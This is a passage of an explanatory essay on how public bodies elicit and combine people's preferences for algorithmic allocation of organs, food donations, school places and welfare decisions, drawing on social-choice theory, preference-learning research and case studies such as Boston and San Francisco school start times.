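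In the kidney survey, for example, everyone compared every pair, and the fitted scores ranked the options in exactly the same order as their shares of comparisons won. Only the order affected the simulated matches, so the researchers could have counted wins instead of fitting a model. The theorem assumes that each option can be scored independently. A linear function with a few weights is more constrained, so its ranking can differ from the Borda count.

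Suppose a charity asks 100 clients whether a food market or home delivery is better. Eighty can walk to the market and slightly prefer it, with a utility of 0.6 against 0.5 for delivery. Twenty are housebound, so the market is worth 0 to them and delivery 0.9. Delivery has the higher average utility, at 0.58 against 0.48. But 80% of the clients choose the market, so a pooled model scores it higher by about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 80/20. The data don't show who is housebound or how much delivery matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college-advice chatbot learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of the customers who rate its answers are well off.

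With two options, a Borda count is just a majority vote. With more, the result depends on which other options are listed. Suppose the charity adds four less frequent delivery schedules, which everybody considers worse than the original delivery plan. The housebound clients still rank all four above the market, while the other clients rank them last. If everyone compares every pair, the market wins 400 comparisons and the original delivery plan wins 420. The original delivery plan now comes first, although nobody has changed how they rank it against the market.

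The longer list happens to produce delivery, the option with the higher average utility. But it would still produce delivery if the housebound clients preferred it only slightly, and the market would then be better on average. If people answer without error, their comparisons contain no information about how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can therefore always rank the options correctly by average utility from such data, however many answers it has.

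The scores fitted to pooled data correctly rank the options by average utility if people's utilities differ from the average by independent random amounts with the same distribution for every option (under mild conditions on that distribution). The kidney or food project could fail this condition if, for example, people agreed about nearly everything except one attribute that mattered enormously to a few.

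A designer can check for hidden disagreement of this kind. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a method that estimates a spread of utilities for each option as well as an average. A wide spread marks an option people may disagree about. When raters had judged chatbot answers only for helpfulness, the answers' visible features accounted for 89% of the variation in fitted utility. The share was 77% when they had judged only for harmlessness, and it fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the two kinds of rating without labels. A low share can be a sign that the pooled scores hide a disagreement, but people still have to find out what the disagreement is about.

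An and Du (2026) argue more generally, in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that the formula a program minimises during training acts as an aggregation rule, whether or not its designers think of it as one. A designer therefore can't avoid choosing a voting rule by fitting a single model.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They study the training of language models, but part of their analysis covers any choice from a fixed list. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses between pairs of options according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. A higher β means more reliable answers. At a β of 5, people choose a perfect option over a worthless one 99% of the time, and an option that is better by 0.2 about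 73% of the time. The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any option achieves, divided by the average utility of the method's choice, in the population where this ratio is largest.

When each person answers one question and the list is long, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At a β of 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only two-fifths of the possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that a pooled model's worst case is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4. They also show that it is always worse than the best possible guarantee and, when β is large, at least about twice as bad.

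An example with a small but intense minority shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. A has an average utility of 0.20, and every other option has 0.08. Against any other option, A gets nearly all of the minority's choices and 38% of the majority's, because people quite often choose the option they value less when the gap is only 0.1. A therefore gets 50% of all choices. The minority's utility gap is ten times as large as the majority's, but it moves the probability only four times as far from one half. Every pair of options splits evenly, so no rule based on the totals can detect that A's average utility is two and a half times that of the others.

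This loss happens because each person answers so few questions. If everyone answered many questions and the researchers kept each person's answers together, they could see that a fifth of the population almost always chooses A. With enough repeated comparisons, they could estimate each person's utilities and average them. Collecting more answers isn't enough on its own. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to the Borda count and many other standard rules, which use only the totals. Averaging estimated utilities also assumes that people who answer more consistently care more, though they may just be more careful.

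Another rule, maximal lotteries, does reach the best possible guarantee. It chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it in a majority comparison. An agency that wants one published formula may find this randomness hard to accept.

The researchers' choice of questions can make pooling much worse. Suppose most people love option C, mildly like A and see no value in B, while a tiny minority loves B alone. Suppose also that nearly all the questions compare A or B with C. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes can let B win slightly more often than A, so the fitted scores put B above A. This is harmless while C is available, but if C turns out to be infeasible, the system picks B, although A is far better on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and that for some uneven selections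 of pairs it has no upper limit. A public body can reduce this risk by asking directly about the options it will probably have to choose between.

These are worst cases, with populations invented for the proofs. They show what a pooled model can't guarantee, but they are little guide to the typical loss. That loss may have been negligible in the food project, where the voters mostly agreed.

### Values inferred from an existing programme

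A designer can also infer values from an existing policy instead of running a survey. Stewart and colleagues did this for the old lung rules, but their method couldn't distinguish favouring a group because its welfare counts for more from favouring it because its members benefit more. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) separates these two reasons for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that from 1997 paid poor households if they attended school and medical check-ups.

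Suppose a payment benefits one household 25% more than another. A government that valued the two households equally would give the first a priority score 25% higher. If the first household's score is only 10% higher, the government has implicitly given it a weight of 1.10/1.25 = 0.88 relative to the other household, or 12% less.

The researchers estimated the programme's benefits using its staggered start. Administrators had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998 and made the others wait until 2000. From these data, the researchers used machine learning to predict how much each type of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then used a second model to find the weights on households and outcomes that best explained the programme's ranking of 6,642 families.

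The programme ranked indigenous households about 47% higher than others with the same income, size, age and education. But indigenous households also gained much more from the payments, so a programme that weighted all households equally would have favoured them far more strongly. The ranking therefore implied a weight on an indigenous household that was 11.7% lower than on another household.

This is useful as an audit, because few people reading the ranking would have guessed it. It is less convincing as a source of objectives. The programme's designers ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, housing and occupation, without these estimates of who would gain most. Perhaps nobody decided to value indigenous families less, and Björkegren and colleagues warn that implied weights can differ from policymakers' real ones when the policymakers are wrong about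 a programme's effects. The method also assumes that any outcome left out of the model is worth nothing.

The weights on outcomes are too imprecise to use. Taken literally, the best estimate is that the programme placed a *negative* value on preventing a day of childhood illness. When the researchers surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021, the typical respondent valued a prevented sick day at about a third of a day's consumption. The residents' weights on types of household were statistically similar to the programme's, except for the age of the household head, but the errors are so large that many different weights would also have counted as similar.

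### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

People can also judge a rule after living under it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four play an investment game for real money. One player received ten coins every round, and the other three each received the same smaller number, or ten in the equal version. Players then decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule divided the fund among them.

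The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used a learning program to search for the redistribution rule that won the most votes from these artificial players, and repeated the cycle with new human data. Finally, new groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

| Rival rule | Vote for the learned rule |
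| --- | --- |
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| Payment by the share of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on artificial players who only maximise their earnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by human players trained for about an hour | 63.3% |

The learned rule mostly rewards people for the share of their coins that they contribute, so a poor player who gives both of their two coins does well. It pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The rule trained on purely self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer ones, who hold a majority of the votes. It still lost overall, because the richest player stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. Designing a rule that people like thus requires predicting how they will respond to it, which a survey about fixed options can't test.

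The learned rule's closest rival was a rule from political philosophy that needed no training. When inequality was greatest, the learned rule won only 47.4% of the vote against it, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that a system trained to win majorities may sacrifice minorities. This is less of a problem in their game, where the poorer players outnumber the rich one. It would be severe in organ allocation, because most voters will never need a transplant and hard-to-match patients are a minority even among those who do.

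### Language models as interpreters and stand-ins

Language models can play two different roles in this process. One is to translate an official's goals into a formula. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health information to pregnant women and new mothers through automated calls. Health workers can personally phone only some of the women, so a program chooses whom they should call to keep as many as possible listening to the automated calls.

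An official types a request such as "prioritise low-income beneficiaries", and a language model writes several candidate objectives as computer code. A simulator then shows which age, income and education groups would benefit under each one. The language model compares these results with the request, picks the best candidate and uses it to start another round. In simulation, this method came close to what people could achieve by adjusting the objective themselves. The official doesn't have to state any weights, and the final code is open to inspection.

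But a request leaves a lot unspecified. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) tested a slightly modified version of the method with requests to favour two groups at once. The method sometimes chose an objective that helped one group and neglected the other, and in many cases another candidate objective would have been better for both. A request to favour people with low incomes also reduced the benefits to highly educated people, which the official hadn't asked for and might not notice.

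To fix this, they let the language model write the candidates but not choose among them. A separate program scores how well each candidate serves each part of the request, and the official picks a rule for combining the scores. Suppose one candidate scores 9 for older women and 1 for poorer women, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first candidate, 10 to 9. Multiplying them, or comparing only each candidate's lower score, favours the second.

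This is an improvement because it makes the trade-off visible. However, the "voters" in the procedure are the clauses of one official's request, and the women waiting for calls have no say in it. Translating the request into an objective more accurately doesn't change that. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), for example, describes further training of a language model to turn health priorities into objectives. It also notes that a candidate objective's quality depends on the whole policy it leads to, so even comparing two candidates is difficult.

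In the other role, the language model replaces the people. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) used 24 exercises in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. About 75 online workers voted in each exercise. Three language models chose projects within the budget, given either the real votes or only the voters' age, sex and education. On average, their choices achieved 67% of a standard algorithm's utility with the votes and 68% without them.

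The models were bad at using the votes, which made the votes look unnecessary. Given the same votes, the standard algorithm did 50% better. The results for Qwen2.5 are better evidence of what the votes added, because it made the best use of them. Under the two more effective sets of instructions, it reached 90% and 88% with the votes, and 82% and 69% without them. The votes therefore contained information that it couldn't infer from age, sex and education.

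The models also often returned invalid answers, such as plans that exceeded the budget. On average, 80% of their answers were valid with the votes and 72% without. All three models are old, and current ones would probably make far fewer such mistakes. But better arithmetic would not reveal what a particular resident wants. Two neighbours of the same age, sex and education get the same predicted vote even if one is housebound.

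## Do not treat stated preferences as the objective

Averaging, voting and pooling combine people's answers in different ways, but in each case the system is then designed to maximise the combined result. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a public body should maximise what people say they want, even if every model predicted its participant perfectly.

### Preferences that should not count

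Suppose two patients want the same liver equally, and one of them used to drink heavily. Of 100 taxpayers who will never need a liver, 60 would refuse it to the former drinker because they disapprove of drinking, and 40 would not. If everyone's preference counts equally, the former drinker loses by 61 to 41. The patients' own wishes cancel out, so strangers' opinions of their characters decide who gets the liver.

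In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences like the taxpayers' *external* because they are about what other people get, unlike personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for themselves. He argued that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals. The other patient benefits from 60 supporters' wishes on top of their own, which is a kind of double counting, and the former drinker's chances depend on how much others respect them.

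In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis. Das quotes a later judgment that the committee relied heavily on "social worth", measured largely by economic status. A program trained on the committee's decisions would have learned the same bias.

But Dworkin's distinction excludes too much if organisers apply it strictly. Most people who answer organ surveys are not patients, so nearly all the preferences they state are external. The wish to get more hearts to disadvantaged communities is as external as the wish to punish drinkers. If only personal preferences counted, each patient would ask for the organ and there would be no basis for choosing between them. Organisers need to exclude contempt while keeping views about fairness, but an answer to a pairwise comparison looks the same whichever of the two motivated it.

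The political theorist Robert Goodin, in "Laundering Preferences" (1986), defended filtering preferences before counting them, rather than only blocking certain results afterwards. An allocation system can do both. A designer can filter the inputs by removing a feature, as the food project did with charities' addresses, and block a result by adding a constraint. For example, a constraint might require the transplant rate of former drinkers to stay within five percentage points of the rate for other patients with the same medical need.

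Removing the feature may not be enough, because a model that no longer uses a patient's drinking history can still penalise the type of liver disease that drinking causes. A constraint on results would catch this, but the agency would have to keep recording who used to drink to check that the constraint is met.

Someone also has to choose the filters, and a public vote could easily choose the wrong ones. In Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, for example, far more people wanted a policy to consider habits that affect health than to ignore them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in training AI models. If most of the people who rate a model's answers don't notice some form of discrimination, following the majority will cause harm. The paper suggests giving more weight, or even a veto, to the people most directly affected.

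Group vetoes are hard to use in organ allocation. Every rule moves some group of patients down the queue, so if each group could veto the rules that hurt it, no rule would remain. A legislature, court or transplant board therefore has to decide which groups deserve protection, as already happens in anti-discrimination law. Part of the objective then comes from officials, even if the designers learned the rest from stakeholders.

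### Wants that shrink to fit deprivation

People also adjust their wants to what they can get, often without noticing. Jon Elster called these adjusted wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen was more concerned with lasting deprivation, and one of his examples is a 1944 health survey near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, although widows were a badly deprived group.

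Food donation could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the clients of two pantries rate their meals out of ten. Pantry A has had little except tinned food for years. Its clients have got used to this, so they rate their meals 6 and expect fresh vegetables to raise that only to 7. Pantry B had fresh food until recently, and its clients rate their meals 5 and expect the vegetables to raise that to 8. An optimiser that maximises the reported gain sends the vegetables to B, even if A's clients are much worse nourished.

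The obvious remedy is to measure nutrition, survival or income directly instead of asking people how satisfied they are. Organ scores mostly do this already. But officials who discount what poor people say they want may substitute their own tastes. Patients often rate life with their condition more highly than the public does, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they have lowered their standards or learned something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that facts about a person's preferences can't settle which version of those preferences a system should follow. Adaptation justifies checking people's answers against the facts of their lives much more than it justifies ignoring those answers.

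### What a ranking of schools leaves out

Robertson and Salehi criticise the set of options that people choose from. From 2011, San Francisco let families rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked. An algorithm then satisfied those rankings as efficiently as the number of places and some priority rules allowed. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system, because families disliked it and the schools remained segregated.

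Suppose a family without a car lives next to a weak school, and the nearest strong school is across the city. They most want a strong school nearby, but they rank the weak school first because their child can get there. The algorithm gives them their first choice, which is a perfect result by its measure, and their ranking looks like evidence of demand for the weak school.

The district gave priority to children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible could attend their first choice, but many enrolled in under-served schools. Parents told Robertson and Salehi that the lack of school buses limited where their children could go, and an advisory council of African American parents reported that Black pupils faced racism even in diverse classrooms. The council wanted the district to create good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods and protect local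 children's access to them, which families can't ask for by ranking existing schools.

Boston had a similar experience with a system that gave parents a list of schools based on location and test scores. A Northeastern University study, summarised by the Boston Teachers Union, found that the system had "diminished integration" because good schools were so unevenly distributed.

Robertson and Salehi add that San Francisco's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. This is a serious objection to maximising parents' satisfaction with their own child's place, but it has less force against surveys about what a whole system should achieve. A parent can put the most popular school first for their own child and still want the district to be less segregated. The heart-transplant survey asked only for views about what the whole system should achieve.

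The options in those surveys were limited too, since nobody in the heart survey could ask for more donors. That limit is reasonable if an allocation rule only divides the existing supply and the bodies that decide how much to supply learn about the demand some other way. But in San Francisco, submitting a ranking was the only contact many parents had with the enrolment system, and researching schools left many with little time for anything else.

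Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight features such as proximity or language programmes and comment on the order of the priority rules. Both methods still elicit preferences, but with a better set of questions. Robertson and Salehi also recommend public deliberation, and they accept that eliciting preferences can build trust where participants have roughly equal power.

### Control over more than the objective

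Bachmann and colleagues take the argument about menus much further. They treat the objective as only one of many decisions about an AI system that people should control collectively. The first is whether to build the system at all. Others include which data to use, who labels the data, what kind of model to train, what results it must achieve before launch, and what information it may use once it is running.

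Approval could be conditional. For example, people might accept a program that filters job applications only if its bias proves low enough. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders vote on which measures to use and then set each threshold at the median of their proposals.

Suppose five groups propose minimum transplant rates for disadvantaged patients in an organ allocation system of 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 95%. The median is 55%, and it would stay there even if the most demanding group asked for 100%. If the best policy the optimiser can find reaches only 52%, the agency cannot launch it. Weights alone can't give stakeholders this protection, because some policy always scores highest, even if every policy is unacceptable.

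The case for wider control is strong in organ allocation. Changing the weights on patients' predicted benefit, for example, could not have made the British liver score count survival beyond five years. But most patients can't judge a choice between statistical models, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent them. They have not tested their framework, and they leave open who the stakeholders would be at each stage.

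Their proposal also combines people's preferences at every stage. This addresses the complaint that people are given too narrow a set of options, but it also means a majority that looks down on former drinkers could influence more decisions.

### Principles that people can accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the role of preferences more fundamentally, arguing that people construct them from their values and reasons. They conclude that preferences are evidence of what matters to people and should not be the target. In their view, an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that everyone affected has negotiated. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it.

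The difference between a preference and a reason matters most to the patient who is passed over. That patient might accept "The other patient would have died this week, and you can wait" as a reason, whereas "Survey respondents gave less weight to people like you" only reports an opinion. The same weights could lie behind both explanations, so the argument is about what justifies the weights and doesn't rule out learning them from a survey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this because they distinguish the rule a system uses from the standard by which people should judge it.

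They also consider what to do when people can't agree:

- Designers could follow principles that people *would* accept if they negotiated. But someone has to judge what those are, and that person has about as much discretion as an official who sets weights.
- People who disagree can often run separate systems. This works for chatbots but not for a heart, which only one patient can receive.
- Principles are easier to agree on than a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible, but the principles may leave the hard cases open. Patients might all agree that doctors should not abandon the sickest and should not waste organs, and still disagree about a very sick patient who would probably die soon after the operation.

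To settle the last case, someone has to say how much expected survival to give up for urgency, which is a question about weights.

### Choosing without knowing your own position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed finding fair principles by imagining that we choose them without knowing what position we will have in society. Rawls thought that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would protect the worst off, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise total welfare.

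Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group of four. The computer randomly assigned the players fields, some with many trees and some with few. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when it added to the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible by helping players with good fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others found out afterwards. The other three players were bots, though only participants in the fourth study knew that.

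| Study | Participants | Design | Odds ratio for helping the worst off, veil against no veil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants know the others are bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

If half of the people who know their field choose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that 72% would do so behind the veil. The first study's estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide. The fifth study suggests that the effect depends partly on describing the principles in words, since bar charts with neutral labels did not reliably produce it.

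After the harvest, participants received a new random field and said which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off now had a good field and would have gained by switching. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had first chosen knowing their field. Most participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest and then got a poor field switched, whether they had first chosen behind the veil (29% kept their choice) or not (33%).

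This is good evidence that the veil changes what people choose, and some evidence that they stand by their choice. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to their principle. Weidinger and colleagues also found that fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil in study 1, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. That comparison overstates the role of fairness, because they measured it from the reasons participants gave for the choice they had just made.

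The veil of ignorance could help where participants have something to gain, as food charities and transplant hospitals do. It would help less with taxpayers who disapprove of drinking, because they have no personal stake in the liver for it to hide. They would have to imagine being the former drinker, which is harder than making a choice without knowing how many trees you have.

The game also makes it obvious who is worst off. On a transplant list, the worst off could be the patient closest to death, the youngest or the one who has waited longest. The experiment's options were limited too. Earlier studies found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total, but participants here couldn't choose that.

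### Deliberation, and a choice of complete plans

One alternative is to have people deliberate before anyone records their answers. Goodin argued that people who must defend a proposal in public tend to drop the reasons they would be ashamed to give. Deliberation may also widen their concerns. In a resource-allocation project described in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), some people who first wanted resources close to home began to consider poverty and income after comparing cases. But meetings take time, which poorer families often lack, and someone still has to turn the conclusions into a rule.

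Another alternative is to have an optimiser produce many complete plans and let officials choose among them. Two school districts have tried this for their daily timetables. A bus can serve several schools if they start at different times, so start times affect the transport budget as well as children's sleep and parents' jobs.

Boston's school start times had barely changed since 1990, and 74% of its high school students started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' health. The district surveyed families and staff about their preferred times, but Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, found the answers hard to use as an objective. People disagreed widely even within a single school, each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses, and schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates.

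The district therefore based its objective on broader aims from public consultation. It wanted later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms, and it wanted these benefits distributed equitably. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. Under the plan the district chose, only 6% of high school students would start before 8:00, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%.

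In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman describes what followed. The consultation had reached about 10,000 people, but families did not see how their own schedules would change until the district published the plan in December 2017. It changed start times at 84% of schools, some from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it.

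Under the plan, about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would have started school between 8:00 and 9:00. At the time, only 39% of white pupils, the best-served group, did. Civil rights groups still opposed the plan because poorer households would find it harder to adjust. The district offered families letters to their employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to redo the calculation for individual schools (WBUR, 2017). The superintendent withdrew the plan on 22 December, admitting "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" in a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*.

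Boston had done much of what the critics recommend. It didn't maximise stated preferences, and people broadly accepted its aims. But the objective gave too little weight to the disruption of family life, and most families could object to that only once they saw their own new times. Bertsimas and colleagues rightly reply that their method can include such concerns, but someone has to discover them first, and in Boston that didn't happen until the timetable was published. Goodman also points out that more stability would have meant less equity, so better explanations might not have saved the plan.

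San Francisco asked for help in December 2020, and Delarue and Martin tried a different approach there with Zhen Lian. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, a simpler estimate of bus costs let them produce a plan in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good plans and gave officials a spreadsheet where they could tick constraints and see the best remaining options. By April 2021 the district had chosen start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the three researchers' paper on the project, reports that all 133 schools changed their schedules and that the district saves more than $5 million a year on transport.

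The paper also mentions a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. *Surprise?* (2023), a student project on the survey, gives an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, based on 5,773 answers, with another 531 respondents leaving the question blank. Asian families averaged 3.41 and African American families 2.98, just below neutral. If 27,000 is the number of people contacted, fewer than a quarter replied. These scores are decent for a change that usually causes uproar, but they fall far short of showing enthusiasm.

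San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts for older pupils, and schools were teaching online, so many families had no school run to disrupt. The comparison therefore can't show how much the interactive tool contributed. Officials, rather than the public, used the tool to explore the options. The two cases suggest that it is a promising way to help officials find objections early, but they provide little evidence about whether it gives families more influence.

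### Does a menu of plans avoid an objective?

Producing a menu of timetables still requires an objective. Nobody can look through every possible timetable, so a program has to discard nearly all of them. In San Francisco it did so largely by estimated bus cost, so it could have discarded an expensive plan that most families would have loved.

Choosing from the menu also implies weights. Suppose plan A saves $5 million and moves 2,000 children's start times by more than an hour, while plan B saves $3 million and moves 500. If the plans are otherwise equal, officials who choose B have decided that sparing 1,500 children such a change is worth at least $2 million, or about $1,300 per child. Choosing which constraints to relax similarly shows which aims matter less to people. *Optimization Meets Participation*, on the design of school zones, notes that people have to make this choice because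 their ideal constraints are often impossible to satisfy together.

Leaving the weights unstated may do little harm when officials are choosing a timetable. They choose one plan that everyone can see, and people who could never agree on a value per child may still agree on a plan. Organ allocation is different because each new donor requires another decision, and a heart doesn't last long enough outside the body for anyone to negotiate a compromise. Officials could still choose among complete policies by comparing their simulated results, but the chosen policy would contain a rule for ranking patients. Publishing that rule, along with the criteria used to exclude other policies, would let patients see and challenge the objective that officials had in effect adopted.

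## Who should be asked, and how much each group should count

A public body that publishes its rule for ranking patients still has to decide whose values the rule should reflect. In the projects described so far, the choice often depended on who was easy to reach. Academics supplied the weights in the heart-transplant study, and hospital professionals were the largest group in the lung consultation. At 412 Food Rescue, the people who ate the food had no vote, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

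### Four claims to a say

If everyone has an equal say, the organisers don't have to judge whose opinion is worth more. This also suits a public service, because almost anyone might need a liver or a welfare payment one day. It works badly when a decision hardly affects most people but greatly affects a few, as in the earlier example, where eighty clients who could walk to a food market outvoted twenty who were housebound.

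Weighting people by their stake in the decision would protect the housebound clients, but someone has to measure the stakes. The charity can't give each of these clients five times the vote of anyone else without first deciding how going without food compares with a small inconvenience, which is the kind of question it was asking people to answer. Stakes can also be equal and opposed. Patients with type O blood and patients with type AB blood may both die without a heart, so weighting by stake can't determine which group the rule should favour.

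A third view is that the people who know most should count most. Surgeons know how long transplanted kidneys last and patients know what dialysis is like, while people who know neither may misjudge the options. The participants in the food project gave the staff the most weight for this reason. However, surgeons and patients know different things, and neither kind of knowledge determines how much one patient's extra year of life should count against another's fairer chance of a transplant.

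People who pay can claim a say in how others spend their money, and people who supply organs can make the equivalent claim about how those organs are allocated. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public* (Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut, 2020) surveyed 604 Jewish Israelis, who said they would be significantly more willing to donate a dead relative's organs if the allocation rules took their preferences into account. Such statements are weak evidence of what families would do in a hospital, but if they are true, ignoring potential donors' preferences means fewer donated organs and more deaths. However, the argument that contributors deserve a say would also give the richest taxpayers the most say and let a family insist that a relative's kidney go only to someone of their own religion, which few people would accept.

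These disagreements matter in practice only if the groups would give different answers. Welfare benefits provide one of the few direct tests.

### What welfare claimants want, and what others think they want

Some governments use AI to process benefit claims. This can shorten the wait, but it has also led to wrongful refusals and false accusations of fraud. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people how much accuracy they would give up for speed. Their first two studies, in the United States and Britain, had 2,449 participants, and a third added 800 Americans.

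The first study surveyed 987 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% were claiming benefits. Participants read that public servants take eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error rate, they chose a number from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). About half gave their own view, and the rest answered from the other group's perspective.

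On average, participants giving their own view accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. About half the participants in the British study received Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The rate in that study was 5 points per week, but the normal wait was four weeks instead of eight, so each week saved was twice as large a share of it. Both rates work out to about 0.2 points for every 1% of waiting time saved.

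In every combination in both countries, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the program, by an average of 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. These gaps are small compared with the disagreement within each group. In the one British combination for which Dong and colleagues report the spread, the standard deviation was 28.7 points. If that is typical, a randomly chosen claimant would be more willing than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 44% of the time.

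The third study suggests why the groups differ. Participants chose between two AI programs, so a general dislike of AI could not affect the answers. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did. An official might well have guessed the opposite, since claimants are the ones waiting for the money.

An average over the whole population conceals most of this. If claimants are 20% of the population and score 5.9 points lower than everyone else, they lower the overall average by

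0.20 × 5.9 = 1.2 points

The average is therefore 1.2 points from the non-claimants' answer and 4.7 points from the claimants' answer. For some combinations, this could reverse the decision. The largest gap in the American study was 12.8 points. Suppose that non-claimants gave that combination an average of 55, so that claimants gave it 42.2. The overall average is then

0.80 × 55 + 0.20 × 42.2 = 52.4

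An agency that treated anything above 50 as approval would introduce the program, even though benefit claimants would on average prefer a public servant. Claimants would need about 39% of the total weight, nearly twice their share of the population, to bring the average down to 50.

Surveying more claimants would not change this result by itself. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what claimants think, but the agency still has to choose how much weight to give that estimate. It could recruit equal numbers from both groups, as the British study did, and then give claimants 20%, 50% or any other share of the total weight.

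### Can other people speak for claimants?

In the American study, non-claimants did not accurately predict claimants' answers, which is a reason for the agency to ask claimants directly. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 6.4 points. Their own willingness was only 5.9 points higher than claimants', so they would have done slightly better by reporting their own views. Claimants were not much better at predicting non-claimants' willingness, which they underestimated by 4.8 points.

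The British study paid participants three pence for every prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' average by 4.2 points, so they corrected for only about a quarter of the real difference. Claimants' predictions were off by 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon.

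Differences in wording probably did little to exaggerate the gap in the American study. Claimants giving their own view read "You are applying for a social benefit", whereas non-claimants giving theirs read that someone else in their city was applying. But non-claimants who took the claimant's perspective also read the first version, and their average answer was only about half a point higher.

The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them is less consistent. The difference is clear in the British study, but in the American study it is small and the estimate for claimants is imprecise. In the third study, claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy by about as much as non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed. However, all three studies support the conclusion that non-claimants are poor substitutes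 for claimants, even when they try to represent them and earn money for doing so accurately.

### Do patients' circumstances change their answers?

Patients may also disagree with one another. In 2011 a team in Sydney brought together 37 kidney patients in six groups to discuss how to allocate kidneys (Tong, Jan and colleagues, 2012, *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*). Of these patients, 24 had received a transplant and 13 were on dialysis, most of them waiting for a kidney. Each person ranked the criteria that their group thought important, giving 15 points to the top criterion, 14 to the next, and so on.

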